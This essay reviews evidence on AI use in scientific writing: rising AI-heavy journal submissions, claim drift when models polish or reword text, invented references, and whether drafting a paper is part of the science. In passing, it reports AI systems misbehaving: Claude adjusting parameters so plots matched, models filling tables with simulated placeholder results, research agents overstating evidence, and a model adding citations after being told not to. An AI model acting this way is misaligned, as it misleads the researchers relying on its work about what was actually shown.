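Heavily AI-written submissions could do worse because weaker authors use AI more, or because AI lets people finish and submit weak work they would once have abandoned. AI could also make the work itself worse. For instance, an author who lets a model write the discussion section might never notice that the results don't fit the theory. Emi and the *Organization Science* editors both consider this last possibility, which Gartenberg and colleagues connect to "cognitive surrender", the habit of accepting a model's output with little scrutiny.

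The explanations matter to a journal because they predict different results if heavy AI use stopped:

| Why AI-heavy papers do worse | The same author's papers, with and without heavy AI use | Number of submissions | What would happen if heavy AI use stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker authors use AI more | Equally good | Unchanged | The same weak papers would arrive in the authors' own words |
| AI lets weak work reach submission | AI-heavy ones worse, unless the extra papers come from new authors | Higher | Many weak papers would never arrive |
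| AI makes the work worse | AI-heavy ones worse | Unchanged | The same papers would arrive in better shape |

The same-author comparison is consistent with weaker authors using AI more, but that alone can't explain the 42 percent increase in submissions. Some of the growth may be unrelated to AI, since submissions to *Organization Science* were already rising before ChatGPT. The rest probably came from weak work that would not otherwise have reached the journal, much of it by authors who had rarely or never submitted there. We can learn little about these authors from the same-author comparison because they have few earlier papers.

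Evidence on incentives supports this. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their articles in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 schools that then increased their output in those journals more than most, and matched them with 48 that had published as much before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions to *Organization Science* rose more from the first group than from their matches, by an average of about one paper per school every ten months. Nearly all the extra papers had AI scores above 15 percent. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the pattern is weaker, and the increase in papers scoring over 70 percent could be due to chance.

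Access to language models can't explain why one school's staff responded more than another's, since both groups could use the same models. In *More Versus Better, Part III*, a follow-up essay, Organization Science's editors argue that counting publications worked tolerably when a good paper took years, but works badly now that authors can write one in days. They don't think using AI has to lower the quality of research.

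The idea that AI makes the work worse is the hardest to test with records like these, because nobody can see the paper that the same author would have written without the model. The same-author result is evidence against a very large effect, at least on what editors notice, but it is uncertain enough that a moderate effect is still possible. Flaws that editors and reviewers miss wouldn't appear in any of this data.

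Another possibility is that reviewers dislike AI prose. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors were unlikely to have recognised AI text in the period they studied, but this is less plausible for later years. ICLR reviewers often didn't have to guess, since 64 percent of submissions to the 2026 conference included a statement about AI use, according to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026). Experiments outside peer review have found that readers discount AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing.

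Sharma and colleagues tried to separate dislike of AI prose from paper quality by grouping papers according to one reviewer's score and comparing the other reviewers' scores. Among papers the first reviewer rated 3 or lower, other human reviewers scored the AI-assisted ones about a point below the rest. Among papers rated 8 or higher, there was hardly any difference. They interpret this as a penalty on weak AI-assisted papers. But one reviewer's score is a rough measure of quality. If AI-assisted papers are weaker on average, one rated 3 is likely to be worse than another paper rated 3, so the gap could reflect a real difference in quality that the first score missed. The top group also had only 29 AI-assisted papers, too few to say much about strong ones.

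Feng and colleagues' citation counts offer a rough check on whether reviewers were prejudiced against AI-assisted papers. If reviewers had been rejecting sound AI-assisted papers because of their style, the accepted ones would have had to be unusually good, and other researchers should have cited them more. The accepted papers weren't consistently cited more, so the counts don't suggest that AI-assisted papers faced a much higher bar. This evidence is weak because it comes from a different field and the reviewers there may not have noticed the AI use.

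An experiment could isolate the effect of drafting with AI on a paper. The organisers would recruit teams that had finished collecting their data and randomly assign them to draft with a model or write the paper themselves. Specialists who didn't know which teams had used AI would then judge each paper's soundness with access to the data. Random assignment would remove systematic differences between the authors in the two groups. Because every team would already have committed to writing a paper, the results wouldn't be skewed by weak papers that exist only because AI made them easier to write. The experiment would need many teams willing to be randomly assigned, and it would miss any harm that AI does earlier, when researchers choose a question or design a study.

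Journals may be able to find out what causes the gap in outcomes without an experiment, because AI drafting is spreading so quickly. In samples of submissions to its datasets and evaluations track, NeurIPS found that the share with at least half their text flagged by Pangram rose from 5.6 percent in 2025 to 43.7 percent in 2026. If almost half of submissions are written this way, the people writing them can't be as unusual a group as those who did so in 2023. A gap that comes mainly from who uses AI should shrink as everyone else starts using it, whereas a gap that comes from AI making the work worse should stay.

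## Can a language model reword a paper without changing its claims?

A single edit by a model can change an author's claim, although the neutral-aid argument assumes that claims stay the same when the words change. Suppose a geologist writes that a mineral sample holds "roughly 1.5 percent water" by weight, and a model changes "roughly" to "exactly". If the true figure is 1.49 percent, the geologist's sentence is right and the model's is wrong. Kaliutau (2026) uses this example in *Same Change, Different Meaning* to explain a test for reworded sentences, which is to look for a situation that the original allows and the new version rules out. An editor can apply this test without knowing the sample's water content.

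The change from "roughly" to "exactly" is an example of claim drift, which can weaken a claim as well as strengthen it. Changing "exactly" to "roughly" would admit values that the geologist had measured and excluded. Drift tends to occur in a few kinds of words:

| Where drift occurs | Original | Reworded | A fact that fits only the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | The effect may persist | The effect will persist | The effect fades after a month |
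| Frequency words | Patients often recover | Patients always recover | One patient doesn't recover |
| Scope | Some streams warmed | All streams warmed | One stream stayed cool |
| Causal verbs | Coffee drinkers had fewer strokes | Coffee prevented strokes | The coffee drinkers also exercised more, and that explains it |
| Numbers | Roughly 1.5 percent | Exactly 1.5 percent | 1.49 percent |

The reworded sentences keep the subject and the general message, and they read as well as the originals. An author who skims the polished version without comparing it to the original could easily miss the change.

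### Essays with new conclusions

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. About half of the 55 took little or no text from the model, and their essays resembled those written alone. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 69 percent higher than among people who wrote alone.

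The experiment randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to rely on it. People without a strong opinion may have been the ones who let the model write their essays, and they might have written neutral essays without it.

The team's other experiment is closer to polishing. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays on self-driving cars, received an expert's comments and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five different instructions: improve the essay generally, make only necessary corrections, fix only the grammar, complete it, or expand it. They then turned each text into a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and measured how far each revision had moved from the first draft. The students' revisions moved a short way in many directions,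 while the models' moved further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to fix only the grammar.

One student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". When asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition about introducing the cars efficiently. The new sentence still concluded that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed.

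The distances probably overstate how much the arguments changed, because this kind of measure also responds to style. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns, which would produce a measurable distance even if the argument stayed the same. The models also received the expert's comments, some of which were about claims and evidence, so they might reasonably have changed more than the grammar. All three were among their makers' smaller models, and they edited student opinion essays, which are very different from results sections. The experiment shows that asking a model to fix grammar can change an essay's conclusion, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with scientific papers.

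### Polishing scientific text

The wording of published papers has changed since ChatGPT's release. Miletić and Falk, who found that specialists preferred GPT-3.5's rewrites, also compared 20,259 computational linguistics papers from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. About 13 percent of the words common to both periods had become significantly more or less frequent. Some of these changes reflect new subject matter, such as the rise of "prompt", and others are stylistic. "Subsequently" and "comprehensive" became more common, while "then" and "good" became less common. Replacing "then" with "subsequently" is harmless, but replacing "good" with "comprehensive" can enlarge a claim, because a comprehensive evaluation covers everything relevant and a good one need not. Miletić and Falk did not set out to trace individual claims, so we can't tell from their figures how often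 a more impressive word made a claim bigger.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers to paraphrase, and had another model judge which version of each sounded more certain. Depending on the model, 37.5 to 64 percent of the paraphrases differed from the original in certainty, and increases were about 1.4 times as common as decreases. When the models paraphrased, simplified and summarised 500 whole abstracts, 15 to 25 percent of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases.

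When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty, the share of altered paraphrases fell only from 51 to 40 percent. Without these instructions, the models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. With the instructions, they did both about equally often.

Many of these shifts must be slight, because the count includes cases where one version sounds only a little more certain. The 129 people who judged pairs of texts for the same study agreed only weakly with one another. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) examined meaning as a whole and found less drift. In that study, models reworded claims in response to everyday requests, such as fixing the grammar or matching a conference's style, and were also told to preserve the meaning. People who compared the versions agreed that changes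 in meaning were uncommon, but disagreed about which claims had changed. If careful readers can't agree on which claims have changed, a journal would struggle to enforce a rule that polishing must leave every claim intact.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to what researchers now do. Models were asked for different kinds of help with 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, and another model then tracked each original claim. A claim counted as softened if the new version made it more tentative or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the new version denied that the authors had shown it. The table gives the range across six models for softening, and the retraction figure for GPT-6 Astra, which retracted the most claims.

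| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 3–11% | 0–0.2% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 11–20% | 0.8% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 15–33% | 6.0% |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 15–33% | 9.5% |

Polishing weakened or removed claims much less often than the other requests did, and three rounds of it in a row made little difference. This somewhat supports the neutral-aid argument, but Liao and colleagues don't report how often claims became stronger. If polishing made some claims stronger, as Belem and colleagues' work would lead us to expect, these figures would not show it.

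Even a low rate of softened claims adds up over a whole paper. The 77 paragraphs contain 482 claims in just under 10,000 words, so a 5,000-word paper with the same density would have about 245. Polishing would soften between 7 and 27 of them, though a few of these may be errors by the model tracking the claims. This helps to explain why none of Yang and Wang's 28 whole-paper rewrites passed their checks, while thousands of single-paragraph edits did.

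### Rewriting for the reviewer

Some of the weakening of claims in the lower rows of the table was justified. Two doctoral students read the full papers and judged 58 claims from paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra had revised to meet a reviewer's concerns. They agreed that the model had changed 48 of the claims, and both called 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. They judged all 20 changes to claims they both thought overstated or false to be warranted, and all four changes to claims they both thought well supported to be unnecessary. One of those four claims was that the journal *eLife*'s plain-language summaries simplify more. The paper's readability scores supported this, but the model, which had seen only one paragraph, wrote that the evidence didn't establish it.

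A model can therefore make a paper sounder by changing its claims, and the author might be grateful, but the author can no longer say that the model only helped with the wording. The model also added many caveats. The students checked 60 caveats from three models and agreed that 36 added nothing new for a careful reader and 3 were wrong.

Authors may still have a reason to keep the caveats. Two AI reviewers scored the rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns 0.7 to 1.3 points higher, out of 10, than the polished ones. When another model removed only the caveats, the scores fell by 0.8 points on average. Four doctoral students who read GPT-6 Astra's versions found the cautious ones harder to read and thought the authors seemed less sure of themselves. An author who tunes a paper for AI reviewers could end up with claims weaker than the evidence supports.

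Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had models polish peer reviews that people wrote in 2017 or earlier. They report that a model may add new content if the user uploads the paper under review or doesn't explicitly ask it to preserve the review's content. A reviewer who wanted only better English could then send the authors a criticism the reviewer had never thought of. Authors who paste in their data and notes when asking for a polish probably run the same risk.

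### Having a second model check the first

An author could have another model compare the polished text with the original. Kaliutau tested how well this works on 80 short passages written by language models. Each passage got one planted change, which altered a word such as "may" in 40 passages, a frequency or quantity word in 29, and the precision of a figure in 11. In one version, Kaliutau changed only that phrase. In another, a model also reworded the rest of the passage but left the altered sentence as it was. Four AI judges decided whether each version preserved the original's meaning. The correct answer was always no. The judges then assessed the reworded versions again, using a short checklist that told them to look at qualifications, possibility, frequency, scope and causal claims.

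| Passages wrongly approved | Only the phrase changed | Rest of the passage reworded too | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages that a judge completed in both versions, rewording the surrounding text raised false approval by 23 to 60 percentage points. The checklist then cut it by 24 to 76 points. In one passage, the planted change replaced "often" with "always" in "We often mistake familiarity for understanding." DeepSeek rejected the change on its own but approved the reworded passage, calling the change minor. With the checklist, it rejected the same passage.

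Kaliutau put a change into every passage, so the experiment measures how well models check rewrites, not how often rewriting changes a paper's claims. A side check gives a hint about frequency. The model that reworded the passages was told to keep every other claim and qualification, but one reviewer found a possible further change in 20 of the 24 rewrites checked. The check covered only one mid-sized model.

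It is also unclear how many good rewrites the checklist would reject. A judge that rejected everything would score perfectly on planted changes. Kaliutau guarded against this by including copies whose only change was an added heading. The judges accepted nearly all of them, but these copies are much easier to approve than a faithful paraphrase.

### When the model supplies the content

A model drafting a paper, or even just its abstract, has to decide what to claim as well as how to word it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts from leading science and medical journals. They looked for summaries that turned a finding about some patients into one about patients in general, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into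 a recommendation. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases, while the Claude models did this least often. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Some broad conclusions are justified, and they didn't judge which ones were. They also used models from early 2025 and before.

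Newer systems have a similar problem when they summarise other people's research. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search for documents and write a report with citations. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another for opposing evidence, and a model then scored how well the conclusion matched what they found. On each of four question sets, at least 22 percent of every system's conclusions were materially stronger or broader than the evidence. The share was 25 to 27 percent for GPT 5.6 Sol, 45 to 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. GPT 5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited. A researcher who drafts a literature review with such a system may report a consensus that doesn't exist in the literature.

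A model can also hedge too much when it drafts. Liao and colleagues gave models a sheet listing a paper's methods and results, without the authors' interpretation, and asked for a discussion paragraph. Every paragraph GPT-6 Astra wrote contained at least one caveat with no basis in the sheet. Most of the other models rarely added such caveats.

*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and 10 preprints that contain blank entries or notes describing results as hypothetical. One submission labels the values in five of its tables "simulated placeholder results", with a note to replace them with real ones. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also co-authored the study of polished reviews, warns that these notes don't prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. People left placeholders in drafts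 long before ChatGPT, but a model asked for a complete results section before the experiment has finished can fill in a whole table in seconds.

### Invented references

References are easier to check than claims, since anyone can look up whether a cited work exists. ICLR's programme chairs found that many submissions to the 2026 conference cited documents that didn't exist or got citation details badly wrong. Software first compared each reference with bibliographic databases and a web search. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign paper's title into English, so area chairs and then the programme chairs checked the flagged references by hand. At least three people looked at each paper. The conference desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, but the chairs report only the total number of desk rejections for all reasons, which was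 779.

Peer reviewers often miss invented references. GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, reported 100 of them in papers that NeurIPS had accepted for its 2025 conference, and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) sorts them into types. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 20 papers with invented references at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences in 2024 (0.28 percent of papers) and 275 in 2025 (2.59 percent). *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that authors cited 146,932 non-existent works in 2025. These citations were especially common in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI help and in those by small teams of early-career researchers.

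Automatic counts of fabricated references can be far too high or far too low. For *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, people checked 464 suspicious references and confirmed that only 30 were fabricated. Even so, the confirmed number at the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 fabricated references in four of 50 survey papers about AI. An earlier version of the audit had failed to extract any citations from three of those four.

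Not every false reference comes directly from a model. According to *GhostCite* (2026), 1.07 percent of papers had at least one invalid citation, and the problem grew by 81 percent in 2025. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, which suggests that authors were copying from one another's reference lists. This old habit now spreads models' mistakes as well as people's.

An invented reference shows that nobody opened the cited work, though the paper's own experiments may still be sound. Polishing shouldn't introduce invented references, but requests for heavier revision can. Liao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review and revise the same paragraphs over several rounds and told it not to add citations. In the later rounds, it cited systems published after the original paper.

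### Human editors and the author's check

People cause claim drift too. The editors in *Writing Matters* had instructions to cut hedges, and the students who wrote the papers approved the edited versions. Belem and colleagues applied the same measure of certainty to news stories that people had written about scientific findings and found a shift in 24 percent of them, compared with 44 to 75 percent for the five models' news versions of the same findings. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study of health news by Petroc Sumner and colleagues, in which 81 percent of news stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, compared with 18 percent when it hadn't.

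But a copy editor should be held to a higher standard than journalists, and experts' summaries of medical articles were not detectably more sweeping than the articles themselves. None of these studies made the fairest comparison, which would give a professional copy editor and a 2026 model the same instruction to polish the same papers, and then count the claims each one altered.

The stronger reply is that authors can catch drift because they know what they meant, though a quick read of the new version isn't enough. The author should ask only for polishing, work a paragraph at a time, and keep the old text next to the new. Software can confirm that the numbers, equations and citations haven't changed. The author then has to compare the hedges, frequency words, scope and causal verbs in each claim, perhaps using a second model and a checklist like Kaliutau's to flag suspicious sentences.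 At half a minute per claim, a paper with 245 claims would take about two hours, which is short compared with the research but uses up much of the time the model saved.

The check can still fail because authors may read their intended meaning into a sentence that no longer has it, or prefer the bolder version. Authors with weak English may not notice that "suggests" has become "demonstrates", as with the translated wheat paper.

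Drafted text takes longer to check. The author has to trace each number to the data and open every cited work to see whether it supports the point. With 40 references at five minutes each, the citations alone would take more than three hours. Explanations take the longest to check. If a model drafting the wheat paper writes that the fertiliser worked because it helped the soil hold water, the team in Henan has to find out whether anybody measured soil moisture and, if nobody did, decide whether they believe the explanation.

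## Does writing the paper do part of the scientific work?

A team that writes its own discussion section for a fertiliser trial has to decide why the fertiliser worked before it can finish the paragraph. If a model writes the paragraph, the team can read it, find it plausible and move on. The argument that AI is a neutral writing aid relies on the assumption that authors finish their thinking before anybody writes the paper. If authors do some of that thinking only while writing, those who have a model write the draft may skip it.

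*Writing is thinking*, a June 2025 editorial in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering*, argues that writing a paper makes researchers think in a structured way, because they have to turn years of data into one account and work out the main message. The editors accept AI help with grammar, literature searches and brainstorming, but object to having it write the whole paper. They also doubt that a model saves much time, since an author can't edit its text properly without first understanding the reasoning.

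The editorial offers little evidence for its main claim. It mentions research on the benefits of handwriting, but comparing handwriting with typing can't show what happens when a scientist stops composing altogether.

Suppose the team in Henan is writing the methods section for its wheat trial. One of them types "We chose the treated plots by" and can't finish the sentence, because nobody remembers. It turns out that the farm manager gave the fertiliser to the plots nearest the irrigation channel, so extra water might explain the 8 percent gain in yield. When they start to write in the conclusion that the fertiliser raises wheat yields, they notice that they planted only one variety. A model drafting from the team's spreadsheet might write that the team assigned plots at random, because field trials usually do.

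Some people hold a strong version of the idea, that nobody understands a piece of research until they have written it up, which would mean that nothing can replace drafting. A weaker version is that drafting is one useful check among several, so an author who stops drafting needs to replace it with another. The team might also have found the irrigation problem by presenting the trial at a seminar, showing the field map to a statistician, or asking a model what a hostile reviewer would say.

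### Reichenbach and Medawar

Many scientists think the write-up comes after the science. Blekhman, in *Just start writing*, says that most labs unofficially rank experiments and analysis well above the manuscript, and admits to having held a similar view for years. Lin (2023), in *Techniques for supercharging academic writing with generative AI*, writes that many researchers feel writing takes time they could spend on "actual science".

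This attitude has a precedent in the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938), which separated the context of discovery, how somebody comes upon an idea, from the context of justification, how they show that it is right. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a half-sleep, when he pictured a snake biting its own tail. The evidence for the ring is the way benzene reacts, not his dream. If only the justification matters, it makes no difference whether an idea came from a dream, a colleague or a language model.

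Reichenbach illustrated his distinction between discovery and justification with the difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how they present it to the public. Presentation is therefore close to what he meant by justification, so his distinction doesn't put the write-up after the science. An author who sets out the reasons for a result and finds one missing has learned something about the result itself.

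The Nobel Prize-winning biologist Peter Medawar asked *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* in a 1963 radio talk. He was objecting to the standard order of a paper, not accusing scientists of inventing results. He argued that putting the discussion at the end makes it look as if the researchers gathered facts with open minds and then saw what followed. In practice, they start with a guess that determines which facts they look for. He wanted the discussion to come first.

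If Medawar is right, a paper is a poor record of how its authors thought, and they must have done much of their thinking somewhere else. This counts against the strong version of the claim that writing is thinking. It also shows a danger that the *Nature Reviews Bioengineering* editors pass over, which is that although drafting can expose a gap, the wish for a good story can lead an author to cover one up. A researcher who tries six explanations and writes up the one that worked, as though it had been the plan all along, tells a clear story by leaving out what a reader most needs to know.

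### Authors who never draft

Most people listed as authors on large papers write little or none of the text. In 2015 the teams running the two biggest experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors. Most of them can't have drafted a paragraph of it, yet the people who calibrated the detectors surely understood the calibration better than whoever described it. So the strong version of the claim, that scientists must write the paper to understand the work, is false for them, at least for their own part of it.

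It is less clear who understands the whole paper. Software engineers have a similar worry about programs written by AI, and some use the term "cognitive debt" for the loss of understanding that builds up when people hand over their thinking. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), the researcher Storey applies the term to teams, to mean the erosion of their shared understanding of a system. On a paper with five authors, the person who drafts is often the only one who has to fit the statistician's results to the biologist's explanation. If a model drafts the paper, possibly nobody has to. A long meeting about the argument might produce the same understanding, but authors who already have a finished draft have less reason to hold one.

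Dictation is a harder case for the strong version if "writing" means putting words on a page. The mathematician Leonhard Euler was almost completely blind in his last years and dictated hundreds of papers to assistants. But he still chose the sentences and their order, so a defender can say that composing is what matters, whether by hand or aloud. The same defence covers the Henan team, which wrote its paper in Chinese before a model translated it.

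If composing aloud counts, conversation may too. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* points out that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed their prize-winning ideas on long walks together. It sets out the argument that if the benefit comes from making one's reasoning explicit, dialogue with a suitable AI system might preserve it. This is the best reply to the editorial, and it is probably right about some conversations. A good listener asks how the researcher chose the plots, and a chatbot may ask too. But a chatbot told to produce a methods section may fill in the missing step itself, and then the researcher hasn't made that reasoning explicit.

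The Transmitter adds that defenders of AI can point to the rise in output reported in the *Science* study of preprints. Even if that rise is real, a count of papers doesn't measure how well anybody understood them.

Writing also fails as a check when the writer doesn't know the facts that would reveal the fault. Some of Diederik Stapel's doctoral students wrote dissertations on data that he had invented. They wrote every sentence themselves and thought hard about what the results meant, but they could not have learned from drafting that nobody had collected the data.

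### A theorem that came from a model

In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song reported that, roughly, an AI model supplied the ideas and they supplied the words. People usually picture AI help the other way around.

Suppose a company wants to connect 1,000 towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins all the towns. A linear-time algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists already had a linear-time algorithm for this problem that relied on random choices. The best algorithm without randomness was slower by a factor that grows with the network, but so slowly that it would never exceed about four on any network anyone could build. Closing that gap had been a famous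 open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

Aaronson quotes the three authors as writing that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal human intellectual intervention. They first verified the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it.

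These authors simplified a proof after a model had supplied the hard part. It is hard to simplify a proof without understanding it, so drafting an argument oneself doesn't seem to be the only way to understand it. They checked the proof before they improved the exposition, so they didn't rely on the write-up to find out whether the result was true. But simplifying and clarifying are demanding kinds of writing, so the case fits the weak version well. People can come to understand an argument by reworking somebody else's, as these authors did.

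Checking a proof may not be enough to understand it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls that in 1985 his doctoral adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him Johan Håstad's handwritten proof of the switching lemma, a result about the limits of simple circuits. Fortnow spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow had none. He says he really understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

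Fortnow's first reading would have been enough for him to vouch for the proof, but his later work taught him why it was right. An author who verifies every line of a model's draft could be in the position he was in as a student, knowing that the paper is right but not why. Writing a new proof also takes much more than writing up an old one, so his experience supports doing the mathematics at least as much as it supports writing the prose.

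People have come to understand AI-found proofs without writing the paper. In October 2026 Moshkovitz spent weeks studying OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim that certain puzzles are hard to solve even approximately. She worked with GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, after whom the conjecture is often named. Aaronson's *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026) reports that she then gave two whiteboard talks and probably understands the proof as well as anyone does. Explaining a proof to an audience that can interrupt seems at least as good a test of understanding as writing it down. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, now asks for a video of an author explaining each submission.

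Mathematics is unusual because a paper's correctness need not depend on its authors' understanding. Many recent AI proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. A theorem that passes is true even if nobody can follow the proof. So in Reichenbach's terms, a computer can now complete the justification, and people can work on understanding the proof afterwards. A wheat trial has no equivalent of Lean. If the authors don't notice the irrigation channel, no program will find it from the manuscript, so their understanding is one of the main protections against error.

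Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist, ran into this problem in an experiment he describes in *Vibe physics* (2026). He used Anthropic's Claude to carry out and write up a calculation in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks. After three days he had a professional-looking paper. He then found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match, and that a serious error near the beginning undermined everything after it. Reaching a version that seemed correct took about a week in all. Schwartz found the errors by checking the work rather than by drafting it, which again favours the weak version. But he is an expert who chose to look for errors even though the paper's finished appearance gave him no reason to.

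### Experiments on writers

Psychologists have some evidence that explaining something in writing shows people what they don't know. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Writing may also help people learn. Steve Graham and colleagues combined 56 experiments with school pupils in 2020 and found that writing about a subject improved learning by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is useful but much too small to suggest that people can't learn without writing.

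*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on writing with AI. The researchers randomly assigned 54 people, mostly students, from five universities around Boston to three groups of 18. One group wrote with GPT-4o, one with a search engine without AI answers, and one with no tools. In each of three sessions over four months, participants had 20 minutes to write an essay on a question from an American college entrance test, such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. They wore electrodes that recorded brain activity, and an interviewer questioned them afterwards.

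| After the first essay | GPT-4o | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggled to quote any sentence from it | 15 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Quoted a sentence correctly | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Said the essay was entirely their own | 9 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The difference in quoting is far too large to be chance, even with 18 people in a group, but it is unsurprising because people remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted. Half of the GPT-4o users claimed the whole essay as their own (last row of the table), although none could quote a sentence of it minutes later. For journals that rely on authors to vouch for their text, this is more troubling than the difference in quoting.

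The electrodes showed weaker connectivity between brain regions in the GPT-4o group than in the group without tools. Kosmyna and colleagues inferred a harm they called "cognitive debt", partly from a fourth session in which 18 people returned and switched conditions. Those who had used GPT-4o now wrote unaided, and their brain connectivity was below the peak that the no-tools group had reached in earlier sessions.

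This doesn't show that the model harmed them, since their connectivity was still higher than the no-tools group's in its first session. People who had written three essays unaided had more practice at it than people who had written none.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise further problems in a comment on the study. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants for a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups. The more common target of 80 percent would have required about 100, still nearly twice what it had. The brain results are also less uniform than the summary suggests, since the GPT-4o group showed stronger connectivity than the search group in some frequency bands. For the fourth session, the results section and the discussion contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately.

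Their most important criticism is that the study tested whether participants could recite a sentence, which is not the same as understanding an argument. The interviewers did ask participants to summarise their main points, which would have been a much better test, but the paper doesn't report how they did.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested understanding more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), though with code instead of prose. They had 52 software developers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score well, and those who had it write everything tended to score badly. This is better evidence than the essay study for the claim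 that handing over the work reduces understanding. It also suggests that how people use the model matters as much as whether they use it.

Two studies of students are consistent with this but can't establish cause. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a survey of students, found that more senior students were not necessarily more careful in using AI, so doctoral students may not grow out of bad habits.

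There is very little evidence on working researchers. The Boston essay study included two post-docs and two research scientists, but they wrote on the same topics as the other participants, such as loyalty and happiness. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), which is about software development, says that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. Nobody appears to have compared scientists who drafted a paper on their own data with scientists who had a model draft it, either by testing what they understood or by counting the errors they caught.

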